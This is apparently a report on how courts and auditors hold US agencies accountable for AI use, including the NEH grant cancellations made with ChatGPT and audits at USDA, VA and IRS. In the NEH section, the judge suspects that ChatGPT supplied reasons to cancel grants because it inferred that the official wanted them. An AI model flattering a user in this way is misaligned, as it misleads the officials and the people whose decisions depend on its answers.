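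Knowing about a flaw and not fixing it is worse than not knowing. People in Tennessee lost Medicaid coverage after the state introduced new eligibility software in 2019. A federal court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) opens with the remark that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law entitles them to. The judge found that the state knew the program was flawed but "dragged its feet" on fixing it, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

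### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells federal courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. The agency had decided that the seatbelts would do little good, but never explained why it did not simply require airbags. Under State Farm, an agency acts arbitrarily if it:

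- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reaches a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

A court judges an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. If the agency does not test its model until someone sues, even excellent results may come too late to defend the decision.

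Federal courts have applied these ideas to computer models for more than 40 years, mostly in environmental cases, and they usually defer to the agency on technical questions. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, accepted an elaborate model of how power plants would respond to pollution limits, but it wanted the agency to disclose its data and assumptions, admit uncertainty, take comments, and keep responsibility for the policy "with the agency rather than the computer". In May 2026, another federal court took a similar view, calling ChatGPT's assessments of humanities grants "the Government's own" (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

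Later rulings by the Washington court show the limits of that deference. In 1994, it rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic model of how pollutants spread, because the model had no rational relationship to the chemical's known behavior. In 2007, it struck down parts of a rule on truckers' working hours because the agency had not disclosed how its crash-risk model worked in time for public comment.

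A fuller explanation can be enough for an agency to win in court, even if its projections stay the same. In 2001, a court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's projections of how much fuel power plants would burn in 2007. Plants in some states had already exceeded them. The court did not require a better model, but it sent the matter back to the agency for an explanation. The agency kept its method and explained it more fully, and the court upheld it in 2004. Because the projections had not changed, this outcome did not necessarily help anyone who thought they were wrong.

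Machine learning makes the explanation harder. Engineers chose the equations in those older models and could say what each term was for. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) argues that an agency using an opaque model cannot know whether it relied on an improper factor, and that the reason a language model gives for an output may not be what produced it. The problem is worse when a vendor trained the model on data the agency has never seen, which might include racist remarks from social media.

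Human officials also have hidden motives, and courts deal with that by checking the procedure and the stated reasons. The essay opposes doing the same for AI because agencies can avoid using AI but not people, and because officials swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing. These are real differences, but a model is easier to examine than an official in one way. The claims agency could run 10,000 old claims through its model twice, changing only whether the claimant had a new surname, and count how many flags changed. Nobody can do that with an investigator. The experiment would not rule out every improper factor, since somebody has to think of each one before testing it, but it would give a judge much better evidence than an investigator's assurance that the surname made no difference.

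Suppose the claims agency had done no such test, and its program head had signed the risk acceptance without answering the statistician's warning. A claimant's lawyer would argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The lawyer might not see the warning, because agencies often keep internal advice out of the administrative record as deliberative material. Test results are harder to withhold because they are mainly factual. The program head would be in a much better position with a short written reply to the statistician explaining what the agency had found and how it would protect the people the model wrongly flagged.

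### When a system is really a rule

Before a federal agency adopts a rule with the force of law, it must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them, and explain the final version. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts statements of policy, interpretations of existing law and internal procedures. It also exempts rules about benefits, grants and contracts, though other statutes and some agencies' own policies restore the requirement.

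ACUS warned that people could sue an agency for not seeking public comment on a system that narrows the discretion of agency staff, or fixes or changes someone's legal rights. The agency may not think it is making a rule when it buys such software. Courts have already applied the comment requirement to a choice of technology. In 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Transportation Security Administration should have asked for comments before it made body scanners the main way of screening airline passengers. The court let the agency keep using the scanners in the meantime.

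*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* is the clearest example involving an algorithm, though the court applied Arkansas's own procedure act. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a severely disabled person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016, the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Many people's hours fell by 40% to 56%, according to Midpage, and some went without food or remained in soiled clothing. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review.

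Seven people sued in January 2017. The state had held a public comment period, but the plaintiffs said its notice never mentioned the new method. A judge temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' hours, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld that order in November 2017. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial judge ruled in May 2018 that the notice was inadequate and barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it properly adopted the rule.

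The department responded with an emergency rule that used the same algorithm. The trial judge blocked the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed the contempt finding and held that the department had properly adopted the rule, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the department had issued another rule and the trial judge had lifted the injunction, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

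The plaintiffs won because the agency had not given proper notice, and the ruling protected their hours for a time. But the judges did not need to decide whether the algorithm measured anyone's needs correctly, and an agency that loses on these grounds can adopt the same system again after giving proper notice. The comment period is still useful if the agency reads the comments, since nurses could have warned Arkansas beforehand what would happen to an amputee.

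An agency's own lawyers need to establish whether staff can depart from a system's output and whether they ever do. The agency can plausibly call the claims model an internal procedure if it only suggests files for an investigator to look at, but the model looks much more like a rule if a score above 80 automatically stops a payment. The lawyers will need records of how often staff overrule the model, because a written policy allowing this proves little if nobody has done it.

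Some agencies now use AI to review public comments on proposed rules. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. Agencies must answer significant comments, but if the software labels an objection as supportive, the agency may never answer it. The person who made the objection could then argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

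### Is existing law enough?

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) and *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies can use machine learning responsibly without major changes to the law. In their view, officials keep control because they choose the model's goal and decide how to use its output. They also argued that a model that makes fewer mistakes than people do should do well under the Mathews due process test, which considers the risk of error. They thought an agency could generally meet a court's requirement for reasons by explaining what it had designed the model to do and showing that it had tested whether the model did it. The agency would not normally have to publish its source code or trace how the model weighed every variable.

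*The Automated Administrative State* (2021), by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, argues that Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can adapt to circumstances a statute cannot foresee. In Calo and Citron's view, an agency loses both advantages when it buys a system its own officials cannot explain and then expects staff to follow it. They thought extra notices and hearings would not fix this, because the agency would still have given up the qualities that justified its power. They wanted agencies to choose tools that would add to their expertise, and did not oppose automation in general.

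All four would condemn Idaho's budget tool. They would disagree about a vendor's system that is accurate, well tested and properly documented, but nobody in the agency understands. Coglianese and Lehr could accept it because the agency can prove it works. Calo and Citron would ask why Congress should trust the agency with the decision at all, and why judges should defer to its expertise when the expertise belongs to a contractor.

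The early cases mostly support Coglianese and Lehr on what courts will order. Winmill asked for testing and a working appeal process, and said he was "not requiring perfection". The Arkansas court would have let the agency keep using its algorithm if it had given proper notice. Houston fits their argument less well, because the district had published a general description of its method and Smith wanted teachers to be able to check their own scores. Calo and Citron better explain why these agencies got into trouble. Houston could not check its vendor's work, and Idaho has spent years failing to build a replacement, which is hard to attribute to a lack of legal procedure. To satisfy both pairs of scholars, an agency should employ someone who can explain the model to a judge and notice when it stops working.

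### What courts cannot reach

The claims model could do a lot of harm without a court ever reviewing it. Each month it wrongly flags 196 people with new surnames. If the agency investigates them without stopping their payments and then clears them, they have no decision to challenge, even after an unpleasant few weeks. Courts generally review only final agency action, which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A risk score or the opening of an investigation usually fails that test. If the agency later accuses someone of fraud, the case will mainly be about the evidence against that person, and the reason the agency first looked at them may never come up.

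The people a model overlooks have even less chance in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has given them a standard to apply. If an agency uses AI to decide which factories to inspect and the model wrongly ranks a dangerous one last, people living near that factory will normally have no case against the agency for failing to inspect it.

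Plaintiffs must also show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In June 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge by two documentary film groups to a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts. The groups had failed to show that winning would remedy their injuries, the judges found, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025). Challenges to AI surveillance face the same obstacle, though this case was about collecting the information, not using AI to analyze it.

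Three labor unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025 over an alleged program to monitor what noncitizens say online and threaten them with immigration penalties. They claim, among other things, that the agencies designed the program arbitrarily, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Seven months after filing, the unions were still arguing that they had standing, as Law360's page on the case shows. If the judge rules that they lack standing, the court will not need to consider how well the program's AI works.

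Other people never sue because they do not know that AI was involved. People who do know cannot sue to enforce OMB's minimum practices, but the paperwork OMB requires may still help in a lawsuit on other grounds. If an agency predicted the harm in its own impact assessment, a lawyer who obtains the assessment can use it to argue that the agency acted arbitrarily.

David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho examined these gaps in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), which grew out of the study they had helped write for ACUS. They studied AI that the Social Security Administration used in disability cases and tools that the Securities and Exchange Commission used to pick enforcement targets. They found that neither public comment beforehand nor judicial review afterward was well suited to such systems. Enforcement tools are especially hard to review because agencies have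 discretion over enforcement and because publishing how the tools work could help wrongdoers avoid detection. Much of the checking therefore falls to the agency itself.

ACUS's 2024 recommendation on enforcement tools advises agencies to set up ways to correct mistakes and hear from the people affected, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*. Engstrom and Ho had proposed, more specifically, that an agency set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the AI, and keep comparing the results. At the claims agency, investigators might choose 100 of each month's 1,000 cases by their old method. If they found fraud in eight of the 100 while the model's success rate fell from 15% to 6%, the agency would know that the model had become worse than the old method.

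In such a sample, investigators using the old method will miss some fraud that the model would have caught, so a program head with targets to meet may want to drop the sample as soon as the model seems to be working. No court is likely to order the agency to keep it going, so it will last only if someone with authority inside the agency, or an auditor who can publish findings, insists on seeing the results.

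## A test case: the humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

A lawsuit over cancelled grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) gave a judge a rare record of exactly what an official typed into an AI system and what came back. The NEH is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museums and public programs. In early April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, in the largest mass cancellation since Congress created the agency in 1965. Three scholarly associations, led by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued on May 1, and the Authors Guild and a group of grant holders sued eleven days later. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for all of them on May 7, 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

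### How the agency normally decides

A panel of peer reviewers reads each application first. Agency staff then make a recommendation, the National Council on the Humanities reviews it, and the chair decides. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints for their knowledge of or commitment to the humanities. The law bars the chair from approving or rejecting an application before hearing from the council, with narrow exceptions such as some grants of $30,000 or less. The chair may then disagree, but Adam Wolfson, who has twice been acting chair, testified that chairs followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

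These strong internal checks apply to awarding grants. NEH cancelled grants so rarely that Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases in about two decades, and the ones he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms. The law does not always require the chair to consult the council before acting against an existing grant. NEH therefore had little practice in checking decisions to cancel grants.

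### The spreadsheet and the prompt

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any at this stage.

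On March 12, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President created that year to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant program or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" with about $322 million still unpaid.

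Wolfson gave them the staff's spreadsheet the next day. They worked from its short project descriptions, and Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications. To find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked not applicable, Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and the government later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

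The phrase "relate at all" is broad enough to cover a great deal of history. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the digitizing of Boston Pops concert tapes, on the ground that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them to satisfy him. She may be right, but she cited no test of this, and the wording of the question alone could explain most of these answers.

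Two of the answers form a rough version of the surname experiment suggested for the claims model. Both projects planned discussions about war and military service. ChatGPT answered yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and no for the one involving veterans in West Texas, giving as its reason that the second project "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, but anyone who saw the two rows together would have had good reason to run a controlled comparison.

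Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the final lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". DOGE labeled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled roughly 400 others without the label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". ChatGPT's mistakes therefore probably affected the outcome for fewer grants than their absurdity suggests, because a grant that got a "no" was still likely to be cancelled. But a "yes" ruled out keeping the grant, since Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep.

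### The acting chair objects

McDonald testified that he had not known the explanations came from ChatGPT and did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel. He still noticed that some of the explanations gave no reason to cancel a grant. On April 1 he emailed Fox that there was "no justification" for ending a project's funding where the rationale made clear it had no DEI component, but he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh both rejected his recommendation.

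The day before, Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or OMB, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff sent the cancellation letters from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's signature typed at the bottom. In the version McMahon reproduced, they told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the grant terms, though DOGE had not checked whether anyone had complied. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. NEH's chief information officer, who had helped compile the staff ratings, told one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

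### The fight over the record

When a court reviews an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the whole-record rule requires the agency to produce everything its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, including unfavorable documents. Without this rule, the bar on defending a decision with after-the-fact reasons would be weak, because the agency could produce only documents that made those reasons look like the original ones.

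The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH. None identified the criteria for choosing grants, the people who had applied those criteria, or the use of AI. On December 18, 2025, the court held that the record was incomplete. Without the rest, the court could not tell whether the agency had met the State Farm test. It ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence from everyone involved in the decision.

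The plaintiffs had accused the government of refusing to search DOGE's records at all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After the December order, the two sides still argued over which documents were privileged. McMahon wrote "Produce the documents now" on one of the plaintiffs' filings on February 13, 2026.

The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs learned about the keyword searches, the prompt and DOGE's control of the lists from these documents and the officials' testimony. McMahon later found that the government had not searched in good faith, and that the court had been misled about whether the first 27 documents were a complete set.

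The plaintiffs also posted videos of the officials' testimony on YouTube. The judge ordered them to take the videos down while she considered the government's objections. She then let them repost the videos, partly because the witnesses were public officials describing their public work.

Some evidence was permanently lost because McDonald had set his messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete themselves within days. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalize the government, but McMahon refused because they had proved their case without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. It would be risky for an official to conclude that deleted messages are safer than saved emails, since the judge excused the loss largely because so much other evidence had survived.

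### What the court decided

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- **First Amendment.** The government had punished grantees for the viewpoint it saw in their work, and for their perceived association with the Biden administration.
- **Equal protection, under the Fifth Amendment.** The government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel.
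- **Lack of statutory authority.** Congress gave power over NEH's grants to its chair and none to DOGE, whose officials had in fact made the decisions.

McMahon left the plaintiffs' arbitrary-and-capricious claim undecided because winning on it would have gained them nothing more. The Supreme Court had suggested in emergency orders in 2025 that some claims of this kind over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The case therefore does not settle whether an agency can meet its duty to give reasons with an undefined term and a one-line answer from a chatbot. McMahon also did not bar agencies from using AI to review grants.

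The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon answered that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not point to a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a brief. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own "for constitutional purposes". That rule would also apply to a careful official who read every answer before accepting it.

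ChatGPT's explanations were also unusually direct evidence of why DOGE chose to cancel particular grants. Officials seldom write down that they turned someone away because of race, but in hundreds of rows the explanation beside a grant mentioned little besides race. A language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but that did not help the government, because Fox had adopted the explanations and defended some of them under oath. For example, he agreed that a documentary about the massacre of Black people in Colfax, Louisiana, was DEI, because "It's focused on a singular race."

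The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, and ordered it to withdraw the letters and notify everyone affected. She did not order it to pay the grants, and she left NEH free to manage them by lawful means. By June 30, NEH was offering to reinstate the grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). The government had until early July to appeal, and the offer did not by itself waive that right.

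McMahon removed the claims over NEH's closed offices and programs from the case in July 2025. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over those closures, which a federal appeals court in New York was due to hear on May 29, 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

### Would better internal work have changed the result?

OMB's current AI rules came out just as DOGE was sending the last letters. If DOGE and NEH had already been following them, someone would have tested the prompt before relying on it, perhaps on 100 grants whose applications NEH's staff knew well. The Boston Pops and Roman laws grants would have stood out within an hour or two, and the tester would have had to ask what Fox meant by DEI.

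At NEH, McDonald found some of these errors just by reading the spreadsheet, but he lacked the power to refuse, a common weakness of internal overseers. If DOGE had corrected every label, its list would have been shorter but had the same legal defect. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," McMahon wrote. She also counted the ratings by NEH's own staff as part of the unlawful process, so putting people who knew the humanities in charge of the sorting would not have made it lawful.

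A civil rights review might have done more. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race, and a reviewer could have insisted on a test like the one with the veterans. The reviewer would also have had to strike "tribal" and "gay" from the keyword list. When asked how he had decided what counted as a minority, Fox said it was anything "focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender", so without those traits he would have needed different criteria.

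The lack of authority was the easiest defect to fix. If McDonald had known how DOGE made the list and had decided each case himself, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker claim that DOGE had taken over his job, but the two constitutional violations would have remained.

If the government had produced a complete record at the start, the plaintiffs could have made all three of their arguments months earlier. In July 2025, before they had obtained any internal evidence, McMahon thought they were likely to win on the First Amendment but not on DOGE's lack of authority. They won on the authority claim only after they had the emails and testimony, and they also added their equal protection claims late in the case.

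The delay was costly for grantees because the July order stopped NEH from giving their money to anyone else but did not require NEH to pay them. Historian Benjamin Holtzman said the terms of his grant barred him from teaching and left him with no other income. His grant period ended in August 2025, more than eight months before the judgment.

Better records would also have helped inside the agency. If Fox had headed his column "ChatGPT's answer" instead of "DEI Rationale", McDonald would have known he was reading ChatGPT's output while he could still object to the method. In court, though, a complete record would mainly have meant that the government lost sooner, with lower legal costs and no finding that the court had been misled.

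Even with a tested prompt, a careful definition and a signature on every page, the cancellations would still have been unlawful, because the government was cancelling grants for the ideas it saw in them. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, and that NEH could still act against individual grants on lawful grounds. The most useful internal review would have been for a lawyer to ask, before anyone opened a spreadsheet, whether the agency could do this at all. The lawyer could have cited the President's orders, which told agencies to act only as far as the law allowed. But DOGE had overruled the acting chair even when he asked it to spare just those grants that its own spreadsheet gave no reason to cancel, and it would probably have overruled a lawyer who objected to the whole project.

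## What inspectors general and the GAO look for

Auditors can ask for an agency's records before anyone sues, and can examine systems that have not yet harmed anyone. The scholars who sued over the cancelled humanities grants, by contrast, needed a court order to get the records showing how officials had chosen which grants to cancel. In 2026, inspectors general and GAO published several reports on how agencies manage their AI. They repeatedly found that agencies had left systems off the official lists and had skipped reviews or failed to document them.

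### How auditors build a finding

Auditors compare what an agency does with what it should do. They start with the rules that apply (the criteria) and describe what they found (the condition). They then work out why the agency fell short (the cause) and what harm has followed or could follow (the effect). They recommend a change, the agency replies in writing, and someone later checks whether it did what it promised.

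For the hypothetical claims model that wrongly flags people with new surnames, the criterion might be OMB's rule that agencies test high-impact AI before using it. The condition might be that the agency tested the model's accuracy overall but not for particular groups, and the effect would be 196 needless investigations a month. The cause is usually harder to establish. If staff did not know how to test accuracy for particular groups, the auditors should recommend training, but training would not solve the problem if nobody had budgeted for the test.

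Most of the criteria in these audits come from the executive branch, including rules that agencies wrote for their own staff. Inspectors at the Agriculture Department relied heavily on OMB's memorandum M-25-21 and on department regulations from 2014 and 2019. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), GAO judged entries in the AI inventory partly against a help sheet that the agency's own AI team had written. The IRS policy on AI calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, so an auditor can ask to see each review.

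Writing fewer rules gives an agency little protection from criticism. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had no written procedures for publishing its inventory, and GAO faulted it under general standards for federal managers, which call for assigning responsibilities and documenting how work is done. An agency can avoid criticism more effectively by deciding that a demanding rule does not apply. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did this with AI chat tools, and the department's inspector general had to challenge the decision before asking about the missing safeguards.

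### Agriculture: 73 uses without authorization

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, the OIG report dated May 12, 2026, found that 73 had no authorization to operate, the required sign-off on security risk. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so seven had both the authorization and the documents.

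The department had broken an old rule that wasn't specific to AI. Its regulations required an authorization for every computer system, including cloud services and systems that contractors provide. The department alluded in its reply to the possibility that some of the 73 may have run on cloud products that had passed a separate government-wide security review, but its own rules still required an authorization for those systems.

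Agencies have some reason to dislike the authorization process. Officials at one agency told GAO that it was very complex and made new technology hard to obtain, and an expert on a GAO panel said that different officials ask for different information because there are no standard requirements for AI. These complaints are a good argument for simplifying authorizations, but they do not explain why a department would leave nine in ten of its AI uses without one while telling staff that all systems need one.

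The inspectors also checked seven of OMB's requirements, and the department had met four. It had appointed a Chief AI Officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published its yearly inventory. But it had not updated its other policies to cover AI or written a policy on generative AI, both due on December 29, 2025, and it had not put OMB's minimum practices in place for high-impact AI by April 3, 2026. Failures on these three requirements are harder to see without an inspection because they concern how the department works internally, while the other four produce something outsiders can easily look for, such as a named official or a published plan.

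The inspectors checked whether the department had identified its high-impact AI by choosing eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might qualify and asking for the supporting documents. The office of the chief information officer had not performed or documented the required reviews. The inspectors picked the eight by judgment, not at random, so nobody can use the result to estimate a failure rate for the other 74. However, officials also told them they had not updated or developed any AI policies, so there is little reason to think they had treated the rest more carefully.

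The inspectors could not confirm that 82 was the right number. Once a year, the department asks the people responsible for its AI to report what they are using, and it had no other way of checking. The inspectors warned that relying on these reports could create "a false sense of security" and allow employees to use AI tools without approval.

The auditors blamed the department for putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance. They were less specific about the effect, writing that the systems "could be vulnerable" and that the department risked data breaches and damage to its reputation. They did not report a breach. Audits of missing safeguards often have this weakness, because auditors can show that nobody checked a system without showing that anything is wrong with it.

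The department agreed with all four recommendations and gave a date for each.

| Recommendation | What the department promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI inventory up to date | A checklist for all technology purchases, which the Chief AI Officer or a delegate approves | June 30, 2026 |
| Assess which uses are high-impact | A department-wide regulation requiring a standard impact assessment for every AI use | September 30, 2026 |
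| Update policies to cover AI | A review of existing policies, with revisions where needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Assess risk and decide on authorization before AI goes on the network | A process for reviewing authorized systems and new ones when they introduce AI | December 31, 2026 |

It is unclear whether the department met the June and September dates. It must send proof to its own chief financial officer's office, and department rules give it a year from the inspector general's acceptance of each plan to finish the work, which means until May 2027. The department could therefore miss its own deadline by months without breaking the follow-up rule.

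Even if the department keeps every promise, there will be gaps. A purchasing checklist should catch AI that the department buys, but may miss a tool that an employee builds or opens in a web browser. The promised review covers systems that already have an authorization and new ones that need one. The department did not say what it would do about the 73 systems already running without one, and the inspectors did not recommend switching any of them off.

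The department may also lack people to do this work, including reading the answers to a checklist. Will (2026) reported in October 2026 that one of the department's technology officials called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" due to cuts.

### Veterans Affairs: a chat tool and a dictation tool

Staff in VA's health system can use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on June 11, found that clinicians were using them for medical work, although VA did not design either tool for that purpose.

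The department had no way of measuring how much clinical work staff did with the tools, so the inspectors looked at an app that two employees had created for sharing prompts, the instructions a user types into a chat tool. It held 135 prompts, of which the inspectors classed 79 as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summarizing, and six had other purposes. These counts are strong evidence that clinical use was not a rare misuse of an office tool. However, each prompt could have been used for one patient or many, so we cannot tell from the counts how many veterans were affected.

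VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. The department labeled the scribe high-impact, so it had to apply OMB's minimum practices to the tool. VA did not give the chat tools this label, although a clinician could paste a transcript of a visit into one and ask for a similar note.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors wrote that the comparison was flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool combines and transforms its sources to produce something new. The difference matters in a medical record because a doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page, but an invented symptom in a draft note looks just like a real one.

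VA's better argument would have been that the AI's output is not a principal basis for treatment, because a clinician should read the note before relying on it. But that argument would apply equally to the scribe. By comparing the two tools, the inspectors could hold VA to its earlier decision without having to settle what OMB's definition means.

The inspectors did not test either chat tool for errors. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found a fabrication rate of 1.5%. Of those fabrications, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Multiplying these figures gives rates of about 0.7% for serious fabrications and 0.6% for serious omissions. Such errors are frequent enough to matter in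 a health system of VA's size. The rates for VA's tools could be higher or lower, partly because they depend on how the user writes the prompt. A fair comparison would also need the error rate for notes that clinicians write themselves.

VA could not supply better figures because it was not collecting them. Its staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched the reports for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient without recording that a chat tool had contributed. VA also could not identify afterward which notes AI had helped write.

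The department's National Center for Patient Safety might have noticed these problems earlier, but the AI leaders did not coordinate with it when they introduced the chat tools. The center's AI lead told the inspectors that there had been one meeting with the health system's digital office about AI, and that further attempts to make contact had not led to a joint group.

One AI leader said the guidance was to cut unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." This fairly summarizes part of OMB's memorandum, but the inspectors quoted another part, which requires practices proportionate to the risks. OMB told agencies to do both and left them to decide which takes priority when a quick launch means going without a safeguard.

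#### What changed after the first warning

On January 15, 2026, three months after starting work, the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a short warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead of waiting for the full report. The OIG wrote that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It sent copies to six congressional committees and subcommittees, OMB, GAO and veterans' organizations.

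By June, VA's AI leaders had added a representative of the patient safety center to the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center was also planning to add an AI category to the reporting system and to teach staff to recognize and report errors involving AI. It had asked for that category in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not made a decision. The inspectors had therefore strengthened a request that VA's own safety staff had already made. This is some of the clearest evidence in these audits that outside review can help internal overseers, although the June report described the category as only planned.

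The final report recommended that VA define which clinical uses are permissible, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and include AI in its patient safety programs. The head of the health system agreed with the second and third recommendations and accepted the first "in principle". The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the warning. The inspectors did not ask VA to withdraw the tools in the meantime.

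The VA OIG inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to help review interview transcripts and documents. They reported using standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and checking the output against the original material. They said this use was not high-impact because they did not base decisions mainly on AI. The inspectors took more care with their own review than VA required for patients' medical records, since VA was not evaluating the prompts its clinicians used.

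### What the inventories leave out

GAO had warned about problems with agencies' AI inventories well before these reports. Its December 2023 review of 23 large agencies found that 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of those 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Its later audits of individual agencies help explain why the problem has continued.

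#### The tax agency

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examined the IRS's internal inventory of 126 active AI uses, up from ten in August 2022. Auditors found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no information on whether the AI was active or on its stage of development. The IRS could leave 65 of the 126 uses off its public list because they were too sensitive or were exempt research.

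Some systems were missing from the IRS's inventory. The criminal investigation unit had not listed several AI tools that gather online information to help build cases. Its officials said that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing them might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. The IRS also had not listed the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials responsible for the contract did not know that ID.me was using AI. The IRS listed other systems late. In November 2022, it began work on a tool to spot possible insider threats, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

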